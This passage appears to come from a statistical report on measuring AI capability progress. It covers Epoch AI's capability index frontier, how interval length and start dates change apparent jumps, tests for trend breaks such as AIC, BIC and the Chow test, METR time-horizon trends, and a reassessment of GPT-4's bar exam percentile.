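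On the other hand, a company's scores can jump because it is catching up. Meta's score rose from 133.0 with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 to 152.6 with Muse Spark a year later, a gain equal to 17 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Muse Spark was still six points below the record when it came out.

### Which models to count for which question

Despite its biases, the frontier is the right series for someone worried about the most dangerous ability available. An attacker needs only one capable model, so the median is almost irrelevant, and overestimating the best model by two points is usually a less serious mistake than obscuring it in an average. But the frontier should be measured on the dangerous skill itself, since a general index can hide a jump in one skill. Open-weight models also merit separate tracking because their developers can't withdraw them once people have downloaded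 them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best of these were 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. In May, Epoch AI had put the gap in general capability at four months.

Each company's best model is the right measure of the state of the industry, with the median of all releases as a supplement. Together they show whether an advance is limited to one developer or has become common. Neither measures which models people use, since a model with millions of users counts the same as one with hardly any.

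The effect of a new method is harder to isolate. Epoch AI keeps separate running maxima for reasoning and non-reasoning models, from which it gets its rates of 14 and 6 points a year. GPT-4.5 therefore counts as a non-reasoning record in February 2025, although o1 had scored five points more two months before. Separate maxima allow a better comparison than a single frontier, but the two groups still differ in developers, dates and sizes. Epoch AI also classes every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning series ends there.

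Comparisons of matched pairs come closer to an experiment. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its model Qwen3-235B, one trained as a reasoning model and one to answer directly. They are the same size, but the reasoning version scored 144.8 and the other 139.0, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The difference equals almost a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Neither version came near the record of 147.5, so an analysis of only frontier models would have excluded both.

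## How the length of the time interval changes the verdict

An analyst tracking the frontier also has to choose the length of the intervals over which to compare progress. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, the frontier rose on 17 days between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5's in June 2026, and stayed flat on the other 1,166. At a daily interval, all progress therefore consists of jumps. Even the smallest increase, GPT-5 Pro's 0.3 points in October 2025, was about nine times the average daily gain over the whole period.

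### The same jump over a day, a quarter and a year

The largest of the 17 steps was o1-mini's gain of 6.6 points on 12 September 2024. The table compares the gain in each interval containing that date with the average gain over an interval of the same length from July 2023 to June 2026. The figures come from scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Interval | Frontier gain | Average gain | Ratio |
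|---|---|---|---|
| Day (12 September 2024) | 6.6 | 0.03 | 200 |
| Month (September 2024) | 6.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Quarter (July–September 2024) | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Half-year (July–December 2024) | 12.7 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Year (2024) | 16.5 | 12.1 | 1.4 |

The ratio falls as the interval lengthens because normal progress accumulates while the jump stays the same size. If the frontier normally gains r points a year, an interval of T years with an extra jump of J points gains rT + J, which is 1 + J/(rT) times the normal amount. At 12 points a year, an extra 6 points makes progress look 3 times as fast as normal over a quarter, 1.5 times over a year, and 1.25 times over two years. In the table, the ratio hardly falls between the quarter and the half-year because the longer interval includes a second large step, o1's 6.0 points in December.

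Short time intervals are better for finding level shifts, and long ones are better for finding slope changes. When the pace rises from 6 points a year to 14, the frontier gains an extra 0.15 points in a week, 2 in a quarter and 8 in a year. The 90% intervals for recent record-holders' scores extend about 3 points on either side, so the extra progress is far too small to detect over a week but easy to detect over a year. But long time intervals leave fewer comparisons. Three years of data contain twelve quarters but only three one-year intervals, which are too few to show how much one year normally differs from the next.

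### Gains by quarter, half-year and year

The next table divides the frontier's rise in the September 2026 edition into calendar intervals. Each gain is the record at the end of an interval minus the record at the end of the previous one.

| Half-year | First quarter of it | Second quarter of it | Whole half-year | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | |
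| Jul–Dec 2024 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 2024: 16.5 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.8 | |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 2025: 12.4 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 7.4 | – |

(Gains are in ECI points; rounding explains small differences in the sums.)

Measured by half-year, the gain in late 2024 is clearly exceptional. It was more than three times the gain in the previous half-year and 1.7 times the next-largest half-year gain. Measured by calendar year, the gain in 2024 was only a third larger than the gain in 2025, because the slow first half of 2024 offset much of the fast second half.

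The calendar years could even suggest that progress slowed after 2024. Grouping the same scores into years from July to June gives gains of 3.8, 17.5 and 15.0 points, where the main contrast is between one slow year and two fast ones. Calendar years hide this contrast because 2024 includes both the slow early months and the surge, and because the index doesn't cover models from before 2023, which leaves no full calendar year of slow progress for comparison.

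The faster pace also appears over even longer intervals. In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. But when only two periods are compared, a large one-off rise can produce the same result as a lasting acceleration.

Measurement error matters more for short periods. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record-holder in mid-2024, at 130, so the uncertainty in the gains of late 2024 comes from the later models. The 90% interval for o1-mini puts the gain for July to September between 3.0 and 8.0 points, and the one for o1 puts the gain for the whole half-year between 10.9 and 13.7. Even a gain of 10.9 is well above the central estimate for any other half-year in the table, but 3.0 would be an ordinary gain for a quarter.

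Fixing GPT-5 at 150 also means that the frontier rises 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025 by definition, in every edition that keeps both reference scores. A new edition can change how much of the rise falls in late 2024 and how much in 2025, but not the total.

### Where the intervals begin

Calendar quarters and half-years begin on dates unrelated to AI. Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, the last day of a quarter. If it were dated one day later, the gain for the first quarter of 2025 would fall from 2.0 points to zero, and the gain for the second would rise from 2.9 to 4.8. Such dates aren't always accurate to the day. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI reported that o1 held the lead for 98 days, which would put the next record on 25 March.

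Moving the start of each quarter by one month changes which quarters look exceptional. With quarters that start in February, May, August and November, the gain from February to April 2026 was 6.64 points, exactly as much as from August to October 2024. With calendar quarters, no quarter of 2026 reached 4 points. This is because GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro set records between 5 February and 23 April, and GPT-5.5 Pro falls in a later calendar quarter than the other two.

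If quarters start in mid-March, mid-June, mid-September and mid-December, the gains for the three quarters from June 2024 to March 2025 are 7.8, 0 and 6.0 points. A period of rapid progress now appears to contain three months with no gain. The zero occurs because o1 was released 96 days after o1-mini. That gap is too long for any three-month interval to contain both releases, but a 14-week interval can contain both and would show a gain of 12.7 points.

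Half-year results are less sensitive to small shifts in the start date, but larger shifts still change them. If the half-years start in May and November, the gains from May 2024 to April 2026 are 9.0, 10.4, 3.2 and 11.4 points, and the most exceptional half-year becomes the last one, November 2025 to April 2026. Calendar half-years divide that surge at New Year, so the half-years on either side each show an unremarkable gain of about 7.5 points.

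Rolling intervals, which can start on any day, avoid this dependence on the calendar. The largest six-month gain in the data is 13.9 points, in a period that begins just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in June 2024 and ends just after o1's in December. The largest gain in any six months starting in January 2025 or later is 11.4 points. Late 2024 still comes first, but by a fifth rather than the two-thirds in the half-yearly table. Much of its lead in that table therefore comes from where the boundaries fall.

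The most recent interval needs particular caution because it may end just before a new release. From June to August 2026, the frontier gained only 0.8 points, less than in any season since the winter of 2023–24. An analyst writing on 1 September could have reported a stall, but GPT-6 Astra set a new record that month.

Extending the half-yearly table past June 2026 would require taking every score from a single later edition, because a model's score can change between editions. Lee gave Astra an early score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by late October Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed it at 169 in *The Epoch Brief*. The three-point increase came entirely from re-estimating the same model, yet it equals about eleven weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

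### Many small releases or a few large ones

The size of the steps also depends on how often developers release models. From January 2025 to June 2026, eleven models raised the frontier by an average of 1.8 points each, compared with 6.3 points for the two records of late 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, changes at the top now come faster but bring smaller gains than GPT-4 and the start of the reasoning era did. This holds for o1-mini and o1, but the four records of early 2024 were smaller than the recent ones, at just under one point each.

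If developers had released only the last record-setting model in each half-year since January 2025, the frontier would have risen by 4.8 points in June 2025, 7.6 in December and 7.4 in June 2026. Two of those steps would have been larger than o1-mini's, and each might have been reported as a breakthrough, but the half-yearly gains would be the same as in the table. A comparison by the day or week therefore partly reflects how companies schedule and divide up their releases.

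Measuring by quarter doesn't fully remove this effect. Since the start of 2025, the quarters with one record have gained 2.0 and 2.5 points, those with two have gained 2.9 to 3.9, and the only quarter with three has gained 5.1. The number of records that happened to fall in each quarter can explain most of this variation. The two quarters of late 2024 don't fit this pattern, because each gained over 6 points from a single record.

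Joining the records with straight lines, as Epoch AI did in its April 2026 report, changes the measured gains over short intervals much more than those over long ones. The rise to o1-mini becomes twelve weekly gains of 0.55 points, about twice the later weekly trend, instead of one step. The apparent stagnation from mid-September to mid-December 2024 becomes a gain of 5.7 points. The gain for the whole second half of 2024 changes only from 12.7 points to 12.1.

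Joining the records with straight lines removes every one-day jump, so the resulting curve cannot be used to judge whether progress was abrupt from one day to the next. An analyst who sees a smooth curve should check which method produced it.

### Choosing an interval for the decision at hand

People who have to react to a new model need an interval that matches the time they have to respond. In computer security, that can be days. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches all users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used this gap to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A defender needs to know when the first model with such an ability becomes available, and an average over the half-year doesn't give that date.

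Other effects appear within months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, which Epoch AI's Luke Emberson put at more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. If the other eleven months of the year had matched the old record, the annual total would have been only about a fifth higher than if all twelve had. But the staff repairing the flaws in June would still have faced more than three times the old monthly record.

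Another natural interval is the time open-weight models take to catch up, which Epoch AI put at an average of four months in early 2026. A regulator or safety team that wants protections in place before anyone can download a comparable model has roughly that long, although the delay for cyber capabilities was longer. An annual review would be too slow, because a model could set a record and open-weight developers could match it between one review and the next.

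Single skills can change just as fast. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, leading models went from struggling to win the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Someone who tested this skill once a year might see failure one year and near-mastery the next, with no results in between.

Longer intervals suit institutions that can't react quickly. For periods starting since mid-June 2024, the frontier has gained between zero and 7.8 points over three months, and between 11.5 and 20 over twelve. An agency that takes a year to write a rule can be fairly sure that models will improve a great deal before the rule takes effect, even if it can't predict which month will bring the largest step. A team with a three-month planning cycle can be much less sure, and may need to prepare both for a quarter with no progress and for one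 with more than six months' worth.

Detecting a faster trend requires enough time for several releases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could detect a doubled pace within two to three months in its simulations, but a doubling is a large change. If a pace of 14 points a year doubled, the gain would be about 7 points a quarter, more than in any calendar quarter since the start of 2025. If the pace rose by half, the gain would be 5.25 points a quarter, barely above the 5.1 points gained in late 2025, and one quarter of data would not be enough to distinguish the faster trend from a busy release schedule.

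When Epoch AI compared trends, it judged each one mainly by how well it predicted scores up to six months ahead. It chose that horizon in advance as a compromise between forecasting far enough ahead to be useful and having enough data to check the forecasts. Choosing in advance matters as much as the length of the horizon, because an analyst who tries days, quarters and years with several starting dates will usually find one version in which the latest model looks exceptional and another in which it looks routine.

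## Statistical tests for a break in the trend

To test for a break, an analyst chooses a set of models, an index and a time interval, then fits two curves to the same scores, one with a break and one without. The curve with the break nearly always fits better because it has more adjustable parameters, so the improvement is evidence of a break only if it is larger than chance would produce. The result also depends on what kind of break the curves allow.

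### One line, two lines and smooth curves

Let t be time in years and y the frontier's score, or the logarithm of the time horizon. The simplest curve is a straight line, in which b is the yearly pace of progress:

y = a + bt

Two joined lines add a bend at the breakpoint τ:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until τ and then grows steadily, so the pace changes from b to b + c and the two lines meet at the bend. Two separate lines each have their own height and pace, so the score can also jump at τ:

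y = a₁ + b₁t before τ, and y = a₂ + b₂t from τ onwards

If b₁ equals b₂, the break is a pure level shift.

Other curves accelerate without a breakpoint. In a quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², the pace rises by the same amount each year. In an exponential curve, y = a + b·e^(ct), it rises by the same percentage each year. A hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), climbs without limit as t approaches the date t₀.

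Joined lines can find a slope change but cannot represent a level shift. In the earlier half-yearly example of a level shift (100, 102, 104, 106, 114, 116, 118, 120, 122), the underlying pace was 2 points per half-year throughout. If an analyst fits joined lines to the first six values by least squares, the pace appears to rise from 2 points to 5. With all nine values, it appears to fall from 3.4 points to 2, with the bend between the sixth and seventh half-years, when nothing unusual happened. Two separate lines recover both the underlying pace and the 6-point jump with either six values or nine.

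### Epoch AI's test of December 2025

In December 2025 Epoch AI compared how well one straight line and two joined lines fit the scores of the 17 models that had led the ECI, among 149 released since December 2021. It tried 5,000 break dates, leaving out the first and last tenths of the period, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. That date was 8 April 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

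Epoch AI judged the improvement by two standard criteria, AIC and BIC. For a least-squares fit to n points with k adjustable numbers, where RSS is the total of squared errors, they are:

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Lower values are better. The first term falls as the fit gets closer, and the second is a penalty for complexity. With 17 points, each extra parameter adds 2 to AIC and 2.8 to BIC. The joined lines have two more parameters than the single line, the change of pace and the break date, but they still have the lower AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4).

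Epoch AI converts the BIC gap into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence for the bend. The data should multiply a reader's odds in favour of the bend by 5.7, so someone who had thought a steady line four times as likely as a bend should now think the bend slightly more likely. One straight line already explained 94% of the variation in the leaders' scores, and adding the bend raised this to 96.5%.

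To see how much the result depended on particular models, Epoch AI used bootstrapping. This method draws points at random from the real data, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some points appear twice and others not at all. The analyst refits the curves to thousands of such sets and looks at how much the results vary. In 2,000 resampled frontiers, the joined lines beat the single line on AIC 90% of the time and on BIC about 80% of the time. Resampling the full set of models gave these 90% intervals:

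| Quantity | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break (points a year) | 6 | 11 |
| Pace after the break (points a year) | 13 | 18 |
| Later pace divided by earlier pace | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Break date | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The interval for the break date ends three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, but those models could still be the cause. The fitted lines must meet at the break, so they cannot show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September 2024, the fitted line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the higher scores.

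To check this, the table adds the missing curves, a level shift and two separate lines, fitted to the same leaders' published scores. Both are divided at o1-mini's release. The first two BIC values in the "all 17" column are Epoch AI's, and the rest are calculated from the scores in its December 2025 edition.

| Curve | Pace, all 17 leaders (points a year) | BIC, all 17 leaders | BIC, 13 leaders from GPT-4 on |
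|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10.9 | 50.4 | 35.4 |
| Two joined lines | 8.3, then 15.5 | 47.0 | 19.4 |
| Level shift, pace unchanged | 8.8 | 46.7 | 31.9 |
| Two separate lines | 8.3, then 13.5 | 46.3 | 19.5 |

(BIC values are comparable only within a column.)

With all 17 leaders included, a single 7-point jump at o1-mini with no change of pace fits as well as Epoch AI's acceleration. The data from GPT-4 onwards are strong evidence against a jump alone. These more recent data deserve more weight because the four earlier leaders have sparse benchmark results and wide error margins. On the more recent data, the two curves with a faster later pace are tied. The scores support a change in slope, but they don't show whether a jump came with it or whether the change began in spring or September 2024. The comparison treats o1-mini's date as fixed. Counting it as an adjustable parameter would put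 the joined lines ahead by two or three BIC points.

### Correcting for a search

The Chow test is another way to compare one line with two separate lines. It uses the ratio

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2] / [RSS₂/(n − 4)]

where RSS₁ is the squared error left by the single line and RSS₂ the total left by the two lines. The larger F is, the more the split improves the fit. If the analyst chose the break date before seeing the data, standard tables give the probability that luck alone would produce an F at least that large, known as the p-value. But an analyst who tries every date and keeps the largest F has given luck many more chances, and the standard tables then make the break look too certain.

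The remedy is to create artificial data sets without a break, run the same search on each one, and count how often the largest F is at least as large as the one from the real data. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied this to a test of research judgement. Each model tested designs experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same separate coding model carries out every design. A tested model's "compute multiplier" is 2 if it reaches a given result with half the computing time that the best human expert needed. GPT-4 scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30.

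The test covered 17 models that were among the leaders when they came out. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the F statistic for a break at every release with at least three models on each side, then repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series built from the single trend line and its errors. The largest F, 26.5, was at GPT-5.2's release on 11 December 2025, and fewer than one artificial series in a thousand produced an F that large. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) after it.

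The correction changes the conclusion for a second measure from the same experiments, the "performance multiplier", which compares the quality of the final results regardless of computing time. Its largest F was 7.2, also at GPT-5.2. For a date chosen in advance, that F with 17 models would have a p-value of about 0.008, strong evidence of a break. After correcting for the search, Jaffe and Sherburn got 0.12, meaning a steady trend would produce an F this large about one time in eight. They therefore kept a single trend for this measure, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

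So models became much faster at matching an expert's result, while the quality of their final results kept improving at its earlier pace. A forecaster could report either a fivefold acceleration or none from the same runs, depending on the measure. The compute multiplier is more relevant for predicting how much AI will speed up research that is short of computing power, while the quality of the final results is more relevant for research that needs better results than experts can reach.

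The date of the break is less certain than the p-value suggests. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of resamples and at GPT-5.4 in 20%. The existence of a break was more stable than its date, although leaving out the two newest models reduced the share of resamples with a significant break to 82%. Eight tasks is also a small sample, particularly since a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks.

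General progress alone doesn't explain the break. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the test using each model's ECI score instead of its release date, and the trend again broke at GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before the break and every 4.6 points afterwards. This skill began improving faster relative to general capability, so an analyst watching only the ECI would have missed much of the change.

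Some evidence suggests a wider acceleration at around the same time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's internal capability index and thought AI probably drove much of it, but found no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders would find the explanation hard to check.

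### Testing a trend on later models

AIC, BIC and the Chow test all evaluate a curve on the scores it was fitted to. A harder test is whether the curve predicts later scores.

For a single new model, the usual tool is a prediction interval. With a straight line, the interval around the predicted score ŷ at a future date t* is

ŷ ± q·s·√(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/S)

Here s is the typical distance of past scores from the line, t̄ is the average of the past dates, S is the sum of the squared distances of those dates from t̄, and q sets the probability. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. That term grows as the forecast reaches further ahead.

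In the December 2025 edition, for example, the scores of the eight leaders from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro rise by 13.5 points a year, and s is 1.3. For a leader released half a year after Gemini 3 Pro, the line predicts a score of 160.4, with a 90% interval from 156.7 to 164.0. The margin on either side grows from 3.6 points to 4.5 for a leader released a year after Gemini 3 Pro.

A release that scores above the trend's 90% prediction interval is a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence of a break. Even if the trend continues unchanged, each new leading model has a 5% chance of scoring above the interval. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten leading models does so is about 40%.

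Out-of-sample testing applies the same idea to whole curves. The analyst hides the later scores, fits each curve to the earlier ones, and measures how far its predictions miss. Epoch AI tested eight curves this way in April 2026. Three consisted of straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once if the bend improved the BIC, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were smooth: the quadratic, the exponential, the hyperbola, the power law y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, and the slowly accelerating curve y = a + t(b + c·ln t).

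For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the later scores, mainly those of the next six months. It then added the next observation, refitted every curve, and repeated the process to the end of the data. It also left out single models, or blocks containing a tenth of the days, to see whether a different curve performed best. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the group of best performers.

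The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). Fitting separate lines allows for a change in level as well as slope, and the fits showed both. But several of the smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that the data were not enough to determine a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of the trend.

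On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, progress did not accelerate, and a single straight line predicted the scores best. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code for machine-learning problems, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. The data also include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

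The exception matters because the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Breaks in the time horizon

Growth in METR's time horizon also appears to have sped up in 2024, but analysts disagree about when. In its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI put the break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. An independent analyst repeatedly removed a random fifth of the record-holders and fitted joined lines to the rest. Across thousands of repetitions, the median break was in late April 2024, and half the estimates fell between late February and early May. Nearly all the estimated breaks came before the first reasoning models,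 but because the fitted lines were joined, a jump in September could have made the estimated break earlier here too.

Doubling times for successive periods suggest a more gradual change. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older doubling time of seven months. METR changed its tasks over this period, so the figures are not a uniform series. If they are roughly right, though, a single break in 2024 can't account for all of the acceleration.

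A smooth curve might describe such a series better than two lines, but it is hard to tell from the data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's task results and found that they matched the past results equally well but gave different forecasts. For the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years, a straight line on the log scale gave a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, and a quadratic gave one from July 2028 to March 2032.

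Individual measurements are too imprecise to show whether the trend has broken. In January 2026 METR noted that its error bars had historically extended by about a factor of two in each direction and were wider for the newest models. Models share some of these errors, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise. Even so, METR saw little point in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

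### How soon a test could detect an acceleration

The tests so far concern breaks that happened many months earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated an acceleration to find out how quickly a new break could be detected. In the basic version, about 60 models appear each year, and their pace of improvement doubles at the start of 2027 while new benchmarks get harder at the old pace. Each model is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers estimated the models' capabilities from these scores alone, fitted connected line segments to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected once the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one passed a set threshold.

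In the paper's main example, the method detected the doubling about three months after it began. Noise in the scores caused the longest delays. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the method found a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

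This speed comes with many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and length of the data. Suppose 10 of 100 monitoring periods contain a real doubling and the method catches all of them. It would also flag about 34 of the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. The paper therefore recommends the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

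On the real scores available in late 2025, the method found a break in April 2024, with the pace rising by a factor of 1.95. This was just below the paper's threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detection. With data from before 2023 included, the factor fell to about 1.7. The threshold would therefore have missed an acceleration that most later analyses regard as genuine.

### Few points, a searched date and a shared artefact

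The small number of data points seriously weakens all these tests, and the points are not independent. Of the 17 leaders in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, ten came from OpenAI, including o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which are enhanced versions of models already on the list. Each leader must also beat the one before it. Bootstrapping by single models treats them as independent draws, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Epoch AI's April 2026 report partly addresses this by repeating its tests on flagship releases and removing whole blocks of consecutive days. The acceleration remained, but the number of independent developments behind it is still small.

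Epoch AI's December test also didn't fully correct for having searched many possible break dates. BIC counts the break date as one ordinary adjustable number, although choosing freely among thousands of dates gives the curve more chances to fit noise. The 80% success rate in resampled data doesn't solve this problem, because the samples come from the real scores. They show how stable the apparent break is, but not how often a steady trend would produce one by chance. *TasteVal* uses artificial series to address that question directly.

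Out-of-sample testing is a good reply to the same objection, because a bend that only fits noise should predict later scores badly. Dividing models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones also removes the need to search for a break date. However, Epoch AI added this division to its list of curves with hindsight, after seeing that reasoning models were important. The faster pace continued into 2026, when Epoch AI's separate trend lines for the two groups were already on record, and this is more convincing evidence.

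The ECI and the time horizon might agree on a break in 2024 because they share a flaw. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the estimated capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Both measures cover many of the same models and put a lot of weight on coding, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of a break than agreement between two unrelated measures would be.

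An apparent break in the time-horizon trend may be an artefact of METR's method, which assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need for it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but followed a nearly straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

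The leading models were crossing this easy stretch at the time of the supposed break. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used in December 2025, the time horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 and 39 minutes for o1 that December. A moderate improvement in ability could have produced much of this increase. The 2024 acceleration in the time horizon is therefore weaker evidence of faster progress than it looks on METR's chart.

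But if the flat stretch had caused the acceleration, growth should have slowed again once models passed 30 minutes. Instead the doubling time fell further, to about 135 days in 2025 and 110 days in 2026. The flat stretch also can't explain the break in the ECI, which doesn't use human completion times. The emphasis on coding and mathematics is harder to rule out as a shared cause. If it is the cause, the acceleration is real but limited to skills that developers can train and test automatically.

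Another concern is that METR has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that the leading models had reached in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could improve its result by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. One reply to the post was that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. This is a good defence of the long trend, but it gives less support to a change in pace that depends on results from the newest models.

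Errors in the human times seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. Including the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling times by less than 10%. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the time horizons of the newest models have grown faster than METR's figures show.

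## GPT-4 in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scored far above earlier models on many tests, and The Decoder calls it "a genuine outlier at launch". It is harder to say whether GPT-4 was also ahead of the trend, because the December 2025 edition of the ECI contains only four earlier leaders, all from a 14-week period.

### Scores at release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, and with the best results from other developers. Its tests included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; HumanEval, a set of short programming problems; and the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers.

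| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| GSM8K | 57.1% | 92.0% | 87.3% |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 | – |

(The last column includes systems that researchers had tuned for the particular test.)

The size of the jump on HumanEval depends on the comparison. GPT-4 was 41 points ahead of Google's PaLM, the best language model from outside OpenAI without special tuning, and 19 points ahead of GPT-3.5. But it was only one point ahead of GPT-3.5 combined with CodeT, a procedure for choosing among the programs a model writes. On GSM8K, GPT-4 had an advantage because OpenAI included some of the benchmark's practice problems in its training data.

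The gains were also uneven. GPT-4 scored 87 out of 150 in the semifinal of a biology olympiad, compared with 43 for GPT-3.5, but the two models got the same marks on three exams in writing and literature. On one school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 30 and GPT-3.5 scored 36. OpenAI also showed people both models' answers to 5,214 user prompts, and people preferred GPT-4's answer 70% of the time.

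### The bar exam percentile

The bar exam result attracted the most attention. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of test takers and GPT-3.5 at about the 10th. This was a rise of about 80 percentile points, compared with about 48 on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam.

OpenAI gave no source for the percentile. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure matched a conversion chart from a February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so their scores are unusually low. Martínez compared GPT-4's scores with those of three other groups.

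| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, essays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 1st | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 2nd | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 0th | 45th | 15th |

(Percentiles. For GPT-4 among people who passed, Martínez's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th.)

The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He confirmed their multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 answering 75.6% of the questions correctly in his test and 75.7% in theirs. He had more doubts about the essays, which make up half the exam. The original graders had no official marking guide or training in bar exam grading, and at first they knew which answers came from the model. GPT-4's multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt, rising from 70.9% with a bare instruction to 79.5% with a tailored prompt that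 included worked examples. Among first-time test takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on this half of the exam.

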